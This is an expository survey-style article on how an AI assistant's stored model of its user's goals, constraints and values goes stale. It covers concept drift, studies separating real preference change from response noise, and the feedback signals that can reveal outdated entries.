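# Detecting when an AI assistant's model of its principal has become outdated

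## What an assistant's model of its principal is and how it goes out of date

An AI assistant that works for one person over months builds up a model of that person: where she lives, how she likes a report laid out, what she is saving for. The assistant uses this model to fill in what her requests leave out, which is often most of what it needs to know. Someone who types "find me a flight for Thursday" hasn't specified the airport, the budget or whether a 5 a.m. start is acceptable. The model may be right when it forms and wrong a year later, because people move house, change jobs, lose their faith or have children, and don't always tell the assistant. An assistant that keeps using an outdated model produces no error message. Detecting outdated models is a fairly young research problem, though much of the mathematics comes from older work on data that change over time.

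An assistant's *principal* is the person or organisation whose aims it should serve. The term comes from law and economics, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses it for those whose instructions a model should weigh and for whom it should act. An assistant can have several principals at once, such as the company that built a travel app and the customer who uses it. The customer's husband isn't a principal, even if he is travelling too and his interests count.

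The *principal model* is everything the assistant has learned or inferred about its principal's goals, constraints and values, wherever it is stored. A *stale entry* is a part of the principal model that no longer holds, although any check made when it was recorded would have found it correct. An entry can also be wrong from the start. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a pretend investment exercise with a chatbot and asking it about real investments almost six months later. The chatbot reported a healthy gain on one of the pretend stocks. That entry was never true, so the fault lay in how the system recorded it.

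*STALE* (2026), a benchmark on outdated memories, describes this with a simple formal model. A user has a set of attributes, such as health, location or way of commuting, and each attribute *a* has a value *v*ₜ(*a*) at time *t*. The assistant has no access to these values, only to messages that each give evidence about a few attributes, and it stores the value that the evidence last supported. The stored value goes stale when the actual value changes and no message reports the change.

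### Where the model sits

In a commercial product, the principal model is spread across several stores. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are short items that the user asked ChatGPT to keep or that it kept unprompted. Custom instructions are standing guidance in the user's own words. ChatGPT also has a memory summary, a high-level profile that the system updates over time, and can retrieve relevant passages from old conversations when a new question seems to call for them. The stores overlap, but their contents differ. A saved memory can outlive the chat it came from, and the summary leaves things out, so no single page shows users everything that shapes their answers.

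Some of these entries are the principal's own words and others are guesses, and the difference matters when an entry turns out to be old. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives the example of the programming assistant Claude Code, where people write one file of persistent instructions and Claude can write separate notes based on the corrections and preferences it encounters. The guide warns that mixing the two can give an inference more authority than it deserves. Profile summaries are nearly all inference. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, looks at a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving a person's memories from another assistant into Gemini. The demonstration shows a log, self-described as "a durable synthesis" of one user. Gaertner points out that software, not a person, compiled it from asides across months of chat.

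The principal model can also be stored where nobody can read it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent on its user's reactions while the user is working with it. After each reply, a separate judge model votes +1, −1 or 0 based on what the user did next, and the majority vote becomes the reward. A repeated question counts against the reply. If the user's message contains a usable correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the judge condenses it into a hint, and training moves the agent towards the answer it would have given if it had seen the hint. With simulated users, the agent matched individual preferences after about ten sessions. What it learned is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so there is no written entry about the user to find and delete.

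*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a related method, which scores candidate replies with a reward model that takes a description of the user as one of its inputs. If a user's long history suggests that she likes statistics, replies with statistics score higher. If the description were outdated, the reward model would score every reply for the user as she used to be, and training on those scores would then carry the error into the assistant's weights.

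### Goals, constraints and values

Askell and Carlsmith separate a principal's immediate desires from her final goals and from "background desiderata", the unspoken standards that a reply should meet. Immediate desires are mostly expressed in the request. The assistant has to infer the final goals and background desiderata from its model of the principal, and it helps to sort the contents of that model by what would make them outdated.

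A *goal* is an outcome the principal is trying to bring about. An assistant that has been building someone's marathon plan holds a stale goal once she decides to give up the marathon because of her knees. A *constraint* is a limit on acceptable ways of reaching a goal. Grush describes a writer whose style guide changes and whose chatbot may keep the old editing rule beside the new one and switch between them. A *value* is something the principal cares about across many goals and uses to rank them. Grush's example is a user who moves away from earlier religious beliefs and says so, but gets answers that mix the old outlook with the new because the system kept both.

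These categories have no sharp boundaries. Being vegetarian is a constraint if a doctor ordered it and closer to a value if the reason is animal suffering. A blood test could undo the constraint, whereas undoing the value would take a change of conviction.

Plain facts about a person go out of date too, but some do so on a known date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of a redesigned memory system for ChatGPT, acknowledges that saved memories "tend to go stale over time", and gives the example of a user who is home from Singapore but still gets recommendations for restaurants there. The redesigned system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. It needs only the date to make that change, but the date can't show when someone has stopped believing in God or started to mind layovers.

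*Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying how people use AI over long periods, argues that a person's higher-level goals can change significantly over months of use, but that most training methods and metrics for language models treat preferences as fixed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism of most systems for personalising AI agents.

### Concept drift

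Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have a general name for the problem. Write *x* for a situation and *y* for the right response to it. A system that learns from experience estimates how the two go together, and their joint probability at time *t* splits into two factors:

P*ₜ*(*x*, *y*) = P*ₜ*(*x*) · P*ₜ*(*y* | *x*)

P(*x*) describes which situations arise, and P(*y* | *x*) describes what the principal wants in a given situation. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of *x* and *y*. It separates "real" drift, where P(*y* | *x*) changes, from "virtual" drift, where only P(*x*) changes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors use *concept drift* only for a change in P(*y* | *x*). This narrower sense is the useful one for an assistant because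 it picks out the changes that make its model of the principal wrong.

The survey's example is a person reading property news. While she is looking for a flat, articles about dwelling houses are relevant to her and articles about holiday homes aren't. If a new editor changes the writing style, P(*x*) changes but her interests don't. When she buys a house and starts planning a holiday, she receives the same stream of articles, but now the ones about holiday homes are relevant and the ones about dwelling houses aren't.

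Suppose an assistant sends a woman about two travel proposals a week. It has learned to put the cheapest fare first, and she rejects 10% of its proposals. Then she has a child and starts to want direct flights. She doesn't tell the assistant, and she now rejects 40% of its proposals.

To see which factor changed, suppose also that half of the cheapest fares are direct and half involve a connection. Before the birth she rejected 5% of the direct flights and 15% of the connecting ones, which averages 10%. Afterwards she rejects 5% and 75%, which averages 40%. This is concept drift, because P(reject | connecting) rose from 0.15 to 0.75 while the airlines' offers did not change.

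Now suppose there is no child, but she has a new client in a small city that the cheap airlines reach only with a connection. Every proposal involves a change of planes, and her rejection rate rises to 15%, although her preferences haven't changed and the old rule still serves her. The overall rejection rate is a sum over situations, Σ P(*x*) · P(reject | *x*), so it can rise because of a change in either how often each situation occurs or how often she rejects proposals in it.

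Detecting these two kinds of change also requires different evidence. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, point out that a system can detect a change in P(*x*) from the inputs alone, while detecting a change in P(*y* | *x*) typically requires labelled data, meaning cases where the right answer is known. For an assistant, the labels are the principal's reactions. Her requests after the birth may look just like her requests before it, so the assistant may need her reactions to detect that the right response has changed.

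Drift also differs in its course over time, and the literature recognises four main forms.

- **Sudden.** One state replaces another at a single moment. A man learns on a Tuesday that he has coeliac disease, and every restaurant list from before that Tuesday is wrong.
- **Gradual.** Old and new preferences coexist for a while, and the new one wins more often as time passes. A woman who is giving up meat eats it four nights a week in January, twice in March and hardly ever by summer. On any given evening she is fully in one mode or the other.
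- **Incremental.** The preference itself moves through intermediate stages. A saver nearing retirement accepts a little less risk every year, and there is no day on which the assistant's figure for risk became wrong.
- **Recurring.** An earlier preference returns. A man whose mother has a relapsing illness turns down all travel while she is ill and takes it up again when she recovers.

The seasons are a common example of recurring drift, but *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "drift" for unforeseeable change and treats a predictable cycle as part of the concept. On that view, an accountant who wants terse answers every spring has one stable preference with the month as an input, and an assistant that detects a change in her each spring has left the month out of *x*. The mother's relapses are unpredictable, so they do count as drift. In both cases, deleting the old entry would be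 a mistake because it will be right again.

Gama and colleagues add that a one-off deviation isn't drift and calls for no adaptation. At first, though, a one-off deviation looks the same as the start of a lasting change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, covers this case with a class of "bursty" preferences, sharp spikes of interest that may reflect a passing need, curiosity about an event or the start of something lasting. A single preference can also combine several forms of drift. The new mother's wish for direct flights arrived suddenly, may fade incrementally as the child grows, and may not apply when she travels alone.

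### Why the failure is silent

*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026), published in Sam Illingworth's newsletter *Slow AI* in November 2026, describes an instruction that went out of date. Illingworth reports that he had told his AI research scraper the year before to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as AI companies' white papers. The instruction stayed near the top of his memory file, and for months the scraper left out the best work in his field. Colleagues kept emailing him papers it should have found, which he took as a compliment to his network until he eventually read the file.

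This is one man's recollection, but it shows how an assistant's model can go out of date even when its principal has hardly changed. Illingworth wanted good research throughout, and "peer-reviewed only" was a fair proxy for that until the field changed. After that, the entry no longer matched what he wanted done with a preprint.

Nothing in the output looked wrong, either. A scraper following that rule delivers peer-reviewed papers, and the travel assistant does find the cheapest fare. A reviewer who checked either system against its instructions would pass it. The work fails only to match what the person wants now, which isn't written down anywhere. Illingworth couldn't complain about the missing papers because he didn't know they were missing, and his only clue came from colleagues, outside the system.

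The assistant's evidence has the same gap, because it receives reactions only to what it offered. A scraper that never delivers preprints never records anyone opening one, so its log shows a reader who seems content with journal articles. The travel assistant is better placed because the new mother can decline a proposal. But a refusal alone doesn't tell it that she wants a direct flight, and her acceptances are misleading. After the birth she still accepts 60% of proposals. On the split above, nearly four in five of those are flights that happened to be both cheapest and direct, but a system could count every acceptance as support for the outdated rule, "cheapest fare first". If it learns from reactions, as Wang and colleagues' agent does, it could come to follow that rule even more closely.

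People also don't reliably speak up when they can see that something is wrong. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to annotate 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", where the reply serves a goal the user didn't have but is plausible enough that neither side flags it. The 79% figure is probably too high for a long-running assistant, since in most of these conversations the user sent a single message and left. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of the remaining failures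 were still invisible. These figures bear on how often people keep quiet, not on how often memories become outdated, which the study didn't examine.

An assistant that treats the principal's most recent statement on a subject as final can still have an outdated model. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated months of conversation, life events change a preference but the later conversations mention only the event, so the latest explicit statement of the preference is outdated. The new mother may well ask her assistant about prams and paediatricians while her last recorded request about flights is still for the cheapest.

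In her case, the only remaining evidence is the proposals she rejects. She receives two proposals a week. She used to reject about one in ten, and now she rejects four in ten. If each decision is independent, there is a 13% chance that she accepts all four proposals in the first two weeks after the change. In any two weeks before the change, there was a 34% chance that she would reject at least one.

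## How often people's preferences change, and how much of it is noise

The travel assistant has to decide how many rejected flights indicate a changed preference. That depends on two quantities it can't estimate from a few weeks with one person, so it has to start from figures for people in general. One is the *hazard rate*, the probability that a preference changes in a given period, such as a month. The other is *response noise*, the variation in a person's answers or choices that reflects no lasting change in what she wants. Researchers have measured noise fairly well, but their estimates of real change nearly always include some noise.

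### Before and after an event

The most direct evidence on everyday preferences comes from a dataset released with *HorizonBench*. *HorizonBench* followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find a realistic rate of preference change for its simulated users, because existing life-course studies follow broad personality traits over years and don't record the everyday preferences an assistant serves.

The participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how spicy they like their food or how they feel about competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

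An event counted as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were underway and had complete ratings, 17.5% qualified (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This percentage depends heavily on the minimum move that counts. The last two columns below are averages over the qualifying events.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Ratings that moved, out of six | Size of move, in points |
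|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

The rate for a single preference is usually more useful to an assistant than the rate for a group of six. At the three-point threshold, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved in 17.5% of events, so about 7.6% of all ratings moved. Participants had picked these preferences as likely to be affected by the event, so unrelated preferences should move less often.

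None of these figures is corrected for response noise. Suppose that no preference really changed, and that each rating had an independent 13% chance of landing three or more points away from where it was two weeks earlier. Two or more of the six ratings would then move that far in about 18% of events, which is roughly the observed rate. But 13% is a lot of noise for such a large move, and independent noise would give an average of 2.2 moved ratings per qualifying event, while the average in the dataset is 2.6. The moves therefore cluster somewhat, which could happen because one event changed several related preferences or because some participants filled in the scale more carelessly than others.

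The natural comparison for the 17.5% would be the rate of change over a fortnight in which the planned event did not happen, but the calibration leaves out delayed and cancelled events, so it gives no such rate.

The sample is also narrow. All but one of the 160 participants reported being between 18 and 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may use a seven-point scale differently than other people do.

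### Asking the same question twice

Another way to estimate noise is to repeat a question after a few days, when little in a person's life should have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with the hard question of which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

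For each repeated scenario *S*, person *i* has a *dominant response*, the patient she chose at least half the time. Her *response stability* is

RS(*S*; *i*) = (times *i* chose her dominant response to *S*) / (times *i* saw *S*)

A person's consistency can be measured as the share of their answers that match their most common one. This is 1 for someone who always gives the same answer and 0.5 for someone who splits evenly between two. On average, participants departed from their most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Two answers from the same person disagree more often than that. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *r*, independently each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is 32% when *r* is 20%.

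Most of the variation between scenarios came from how close the choice was. In the easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient; in the hardest, the features split four against four. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each pair was for each person. They used her other answers to work out a weight β for every feature *F*, added up the weighted differences between patients A and B, and took

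difficulty = −|Σ β*F* · (A*F* − B*F*)|

A value of zero means that she has no reason to prefer either patient, and more negative values mean an easier choice. People were less stable on choices they found difficult, and people who weighed more features were less stable overall. Those who took longer also tended to be slightly less stable, which is evidence against carelessness as the main explanation.

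*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, found the same pattern. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of the two experiments had 52 participants, and only five of them were perfectly consistent. Participants departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 12% to 14% of the time on pairs that divided the group. They had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks can't account for much of the inconsistency.

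*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides evidence closer to what an assistant actually gets than choices about allocating kidneys. Participants compared pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them returned three days later to judge some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 repeats. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a very small sample, and a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a mismatch.

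### Comparing what two sessions teach a model

Repeated questions cover only a handful of cases. To see whether a person's whole way of deciding had moved, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to her 60 answers from each session. They then had pairs of these models predict her choice in 10,000 random comparisons. Leaving aside a technical correction for division by zero, the *model stability* between sessions *j*₁ and *j*₂ is the average over random sets of comparisons of

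MS(*j*₁, *j*₂; *i*) = (*p*obs − *p*exp) / (1 − *p*exp)

where *p*obs is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and *p*exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was only −0.12, but it is some of the better evidence that the differences between sessions were not all noise, because noise alone would make sessions one day apart differ as much as sessions ten days apart.

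Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who always followed one fixed rule, and fitted a separate model to the chooser's answers from each session. These models agreed on only 88% to 90% of new cases, because each had learned from a different small set of examples. Models of real participants agreed on 80% to 85%. A chooser who never changed therefore produced more than half as much disagreement between models as real people did. An assistant that learned one model of its principal from March data and another from April data would find differences between them even if the principal's preferences had stayed the same.

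To see how people's decisions shifted, Keswani and colleagues also split participants at the median on both kinds of stability. The 196 people with steady answers tended to simplify their decisions, relying more over the sessions on the feature they cared about most. Another 55 had steady models but unsteady answers. They weighed many features throughout, which left many close calls. The remaining 153 were unsteady on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

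It is hard to say which of these shifts an assistant should follow. Someone who ends up basing her choices on a single feature may have worked out what matters to her, or may be tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from choices alone, because the choices don't include the reasons.

Unsteady people were also harder to predict. When a neural network was trained on some of one person's answers and tested on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though it did worse than the individual networks for every group. For people unsteady on both measures, predictions also got worse the further a session was from the training session, a trend that was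 statistically significant for three of the four training sessions tested. This happened within two weeks, without any recorded life event.

### Months and years

Studies over longer periods also have to separate change from noise. In the largest of them, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 people who had answered questions about risk at least twice. Researchers usually summarize such data with the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. Noise lowers this correlation even over a short interval, and real change lowers it further as the interval grows. By fitting a curve to correlations over many intervals, Bagaïni and colleagues could estimate noise and change separately.

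*Reliability* is the proportion of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-ratings ("are you generally willing to take risks?") but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. With the noise set aside, both kinds of measure showed some change and a good deal of long-term stability. For comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a correlation of 0.8 between scores taken one or two weeks apart as the standard for a reliable measure.

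An assistant that infers risk appetite from a few investment choices is using a measure closer to the lottery task than to the self-rating. These two kinds of measure barely correlate; Bagaïni and colleagues put the average correlation between categories at around 0.1 or lower. If a principal tells her assistant that she is cautious and then buys a volatile fund, the mismatch is therefore weak evidence that her risk appetite has changed since the assistant recorded it.

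Self-rated risk preferences are most stable in middle age. If everyday tastes follow the same pattern, the young participants in the HorizonBench dataset may have changed more than a 50-year-old principal would.

In advance care planning, seriously ill patients say what treatment they would want near the end of life, and doctors consult the record when the time comes, much as an AI assistant consults a saved memory. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that recorded such patients' goals or preferences at least twice. In ten of the studies, half or more of the patients changed theirs at least once.

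That may overstate how quickly preferences change, because patients who are asked more often have more chances to change their answer at least once. If patients never changed their minds but gave an untypical answer 10% of the time, 18% of them would appear to have changed after two assessments, and 52% after seven, the most in any of the studies. Among the 15 good-quality studies, Murali and colleagues found that each extra assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed, while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If lasting changes happened at a steady rate, longer studies should have found more of them. But 15 studies are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in many other ways.

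Noise can't explain all of the changes, because they were more common among patients who were distressed or who misunderstood their prognosis, and recently hospitalised patients tended to move towards wanting to die at home. Some of these shifts may come and go with the patient's condition. Murali and colleagues mention a study that asked terminally ill people about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions. In another study, with only two assessments over six years, fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals.

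How stable a preference is depends heavily on its type. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Five of the six preferences, including comfort and independence, kept the same importance for at least 80% of participants. The sixth, extending life, did so for only 61%. It also had the most "don't know" answers, 8% against 3% overall. As with the kidneys, people changed their answers most on the question where they seemed least settled to begin with.

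### Why people don't give notice

People mostly can't foresee how their preferences will change, so they usually can't tell the assistant which entries to review and when. In work from 2003 that *HorizonBench* draws on, the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they actually will, which they called *projection bias*. Murali and colleagues use it to explain why instructions for end-of-life care go out of date, since patients assume they will still want the same things when they are sicker and more frightened.

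If the new mother expected to go on caring mainly about price, she had no reason to tell her assistant during the pregnancy that she would soon want direct flights. Asking her wouldn't have helped much, since projection bias would have affected her answer too. For the same reason, if an assistant sets its hazard rate by asking people how long a preference will last, the rate will probably be too low.

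The HorizonBench participants predicted their own ratings for each later survey, so the dataset can be used to test for projection bias in everyday preferences. If the bias is present, their predictions should change less over time than their actual ratings. Response noise would also make the actual ratings vary more, so a fair test has to look for change beyond what noise would produce.

### A different situation or a different person

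People also behave differently because they are in different situations. Psychologists divide what they observe of a person into a stable *trait*, a *state* that depends on the occasion, and measurement error. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied this to 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts per person from three different communities. A language model estimated 26 characteristics from each post, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. The team then calculated

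ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

This intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from lasting differences between people, was 26% to 28%. Harry and colleagues attribute the other 72% to 74% to people's temporary states, and conclude that context has two to three times as much influence as stable character on how people come across.

The formula doesn't support quite that much, because it estimates state and error together. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) likewise notes that the figure includes measurement noise. Harry and colleagues anticipate this objection, pointing out that the result was nearly identical across all 26 characteristics and across two methods of extracting them. But equally noisy measurements could also produce nearly identical results. The two methods' scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06.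 Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, and point out that the methods agreed much better on the overall shape of a person's profile. However, a correlation doesn't change when one method scores higher or uses a wider range, so calibration is at best part of the explanation. The 72% to 74% is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of context.

Even a much smaller effect would matter for detecting change. Suppose a woman wants short answers at the office and long ones on Sunday. When she starts using the assistant at work, her reactions change even though her preferences haven't, as with the accountant who wants terse answers every spring.

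### What a changed answer means

Researchers disagree about why people sometimes give a different answer to the same question. The simplest explanation is that their preferences are stable but they report them with error. If so, an assistant should average over many observations and react slowly to any single one. This explanation fits the results on easy and hard choices well, because a small error can reverse a close choice but not an easy one.

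A more radical account holds that people often have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of work on this idea to criticise how AI companies train models on human ratings. Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions varied in a way that was close to random between surveys months apart. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in ratings of AI replies. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Another scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

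Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases of inconsistent ratings. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these proportions don't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

If a preference is constructed in this way, there is no old value that could become outdated. An assistant that recorded "prefers balanced answers" has stored the result of one occasion, and a detector that monitors this entry will report a change whenever the wording of the question or the person's mood changes. Asking again produces another answer that depends on the occasion. It would be better to record the circumstances with each answer and compare only answers given in similar circumstances.

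When a preference has really changed, the old evidence is misleading, and averaging it with the new makes the estimate worse. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of AI-generated images and rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers went through images with differing scores and concluded that the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. With a single annotator, this is only an illustration, but it is sensible to check whether answers moved mostly in one direction, as they should after a change of standards, because noise scatters them both ways.

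The three accounts can all be true of one person, who may have firm views on cost, none on tone and a recently changed mind about meat. Answers that differ when the questions come minutes apart reflect noise or construction, while differences that grow with the interval suggest that the preference has changed. If merely rewording a question changes the answer, the person probably didn't have much of a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues add that genuine preferences tend to predict what people do and to fit with their related attitudes.

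The noisier a principal's choices are, the more evidence an assistant needs to conclude that a preference has changed. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a preference has changed since the assistant last confirmed it, and the principal then makes a choice that contradicts it. Assume that she would follow a new preference as consistently as she followed the old one. With 1% noise, as in Boerstler and colleagues' easy cases, that choice raises the probability of a change to 67%. With 20% noise, as in the hardest kidney choices, it raises the probability to only 8%, and the assistant needs three contrary choices in a row before a change is more likely than not. Knowing about a relevant life event helps by raising the starting probability. If that probability is 7.6%, the rate in the HorizonBench dataset, two contrary choices are enough. These calculations treat the choices as independent. Three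 choices made in the same bad week, or in reply to the same leading question, are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

### Rates to start from

None of these studies estimates a monthly hazard rate for an everyday preference with the noise removed. Designers of assistants have to work from the figures below, which measure different things over different intervals, so they shouldn't be ranked against one another.

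| Type of preference | Time between measurements | What varied | How to use the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday preferences linked to an event that happened (*HorizonBench*) | 2 weeks | About 7.6% of ratings took part in a shift of 3 points or more | Change and noise together, in young adults |
| Choices with a clearly better option (Boerstler and colleagues) | Up to 2 weeks | 1% of answers or fewer departed from the person's usual one | Noise; one contrary choice means a lot |
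| Close moral choices (Boerstler and colleagues; Keswani and colleagues) | Up to 2 weeks | 12–14% of answers, and up to 20% in the least stable scenario | Mostly noise, with slight drift |
| Which of two assistant replies is better (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 3 days | 26% of strong verdicts and 41% of slight ones didn't repeat | Noise, from only ten people |
| Attitude to risk (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Up to several years | Random error made up 39% of the variation in self-ratings and 75% in behavioural tasks | Noise, estimated separately from change |
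| Comfort, independence and similar care preferences (*The stability of care preferences following acute illness*) | 24 weeks | 14–20% of people changed their rating of importance | Change and noise together |
| Importance of extending life (same study) | 24 weeks | 39% of people | As above, with more people unsure from the start |
| End-of-life goals and preferences in serious illness (Murali and colleagues) | From the same day to 6 years | Half or more of the patients, in 10 of 25 studies | Rises with the number of times someone asks |

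## Which signals show that the model no longer fits

An assistant that knows roughly how noisy its principal's choices are still has to decide which of her reactions to watch. It can't get the same information by checking its own work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise replies that real users had criticised, once with the criticism in view and once without it. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without. When only the version written with the criticism fixed the problem, a stronger model that compared the two versions without seeing the criticism preferred the fixed one 34% of the time. Any user might have made these criticisms. A preference that only one person holds should be harder still to detect, because nothing in the reply itself is wrong.

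### From corrections to silence

A stated correction is the quickest signal. If the new mother types "no more connections, please", the assistant can change its rule before the next proposal. But most corrections are about the task at hand. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents. The developers pushed back on 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Yet the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects often while keeping the same goal. Developers changed their goal mid-session in only 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others.

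Some corrections contain information about the person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort criticisms from real chats, and it classified 47.9% as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. The rest included personal ones, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Even that correction may reflect a dinner guest's diet rather than the user's.

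Users can also reveal a change without criticizing the assistant. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, uses a language model to detect pushback. Its instructions exclude messages that only add information the agent couldn't have had. This is fair to the agent, but a search for stale entries should include such messages, for example "we have a baby now".

An assistant may keep using an old value after the user corrects it. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight language models in booking conversations where a user replaces one value with another. To measure how much a model relied on the old value, they blocked its access to the user's original mention of that value. This weakened the model's preference for the old value by an average of 14.7 log-probability units while the value was current, and still by 6.3 units after the user had replaced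 it. Four turns after an update, half of the models relied more on the original mention of the old value than on that of the new one.

Repeated requests are harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that feedback makes up more than half of what users write in the later turns of long conversations, and that little of it is praise. A user who rephrases a question within one chat has probably just had a poor reply. But if she asks every Monday for a shorter report, the assistant's record of the length she prefers is probably missing or out of date. Software can also miss such feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none, though newer models should do better.

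An edit is usually more informative than a rejection because it includes the version the person wanted. *Promptile* (2026), a system that suggests reusable pieces of prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each piece. If the user often rejects a piece in a particular situation, the system suggests it less in similar ones. But many edits apply only to the case at hand, so *DoubleAgents* (2025), which drafts outreach emails, learns from edits to format and style and ignores edits to content, such as dates. That rule avoids a lot of noise, but it would miss the change when a father starts moving every 8 a.m. meeting to 10 because of the school run.

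Another way to filter out one-off edits is to average over many sessions. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, point out that a single follow-up may reflect progress on the task, a new topic or a factual correction. They measure how the assistant's internal state differs before and after feedback in each session, average these differences for each user, and use the result to steer later replies. With 40 simulated users, this improved replies on new topics. But the average gives every session equal weight, so if a user changes after 40 sessions, the old sessions still make up 80% of the average ten sessions later.

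When people redo an assistant's work by hand, their changes show what they wanted, but the assistant often can't see them. The new mother may ignore a proposal and book a direct flight on the airline's own site. In the coding sessions, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced made it into the developers' saved versions. Developers deleted 29.8% and the agents overwrote 8.1%, which leaves about 3% that developers rewrote. The share of code that survives is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. It rose to 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly everything, and Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less careful checking.

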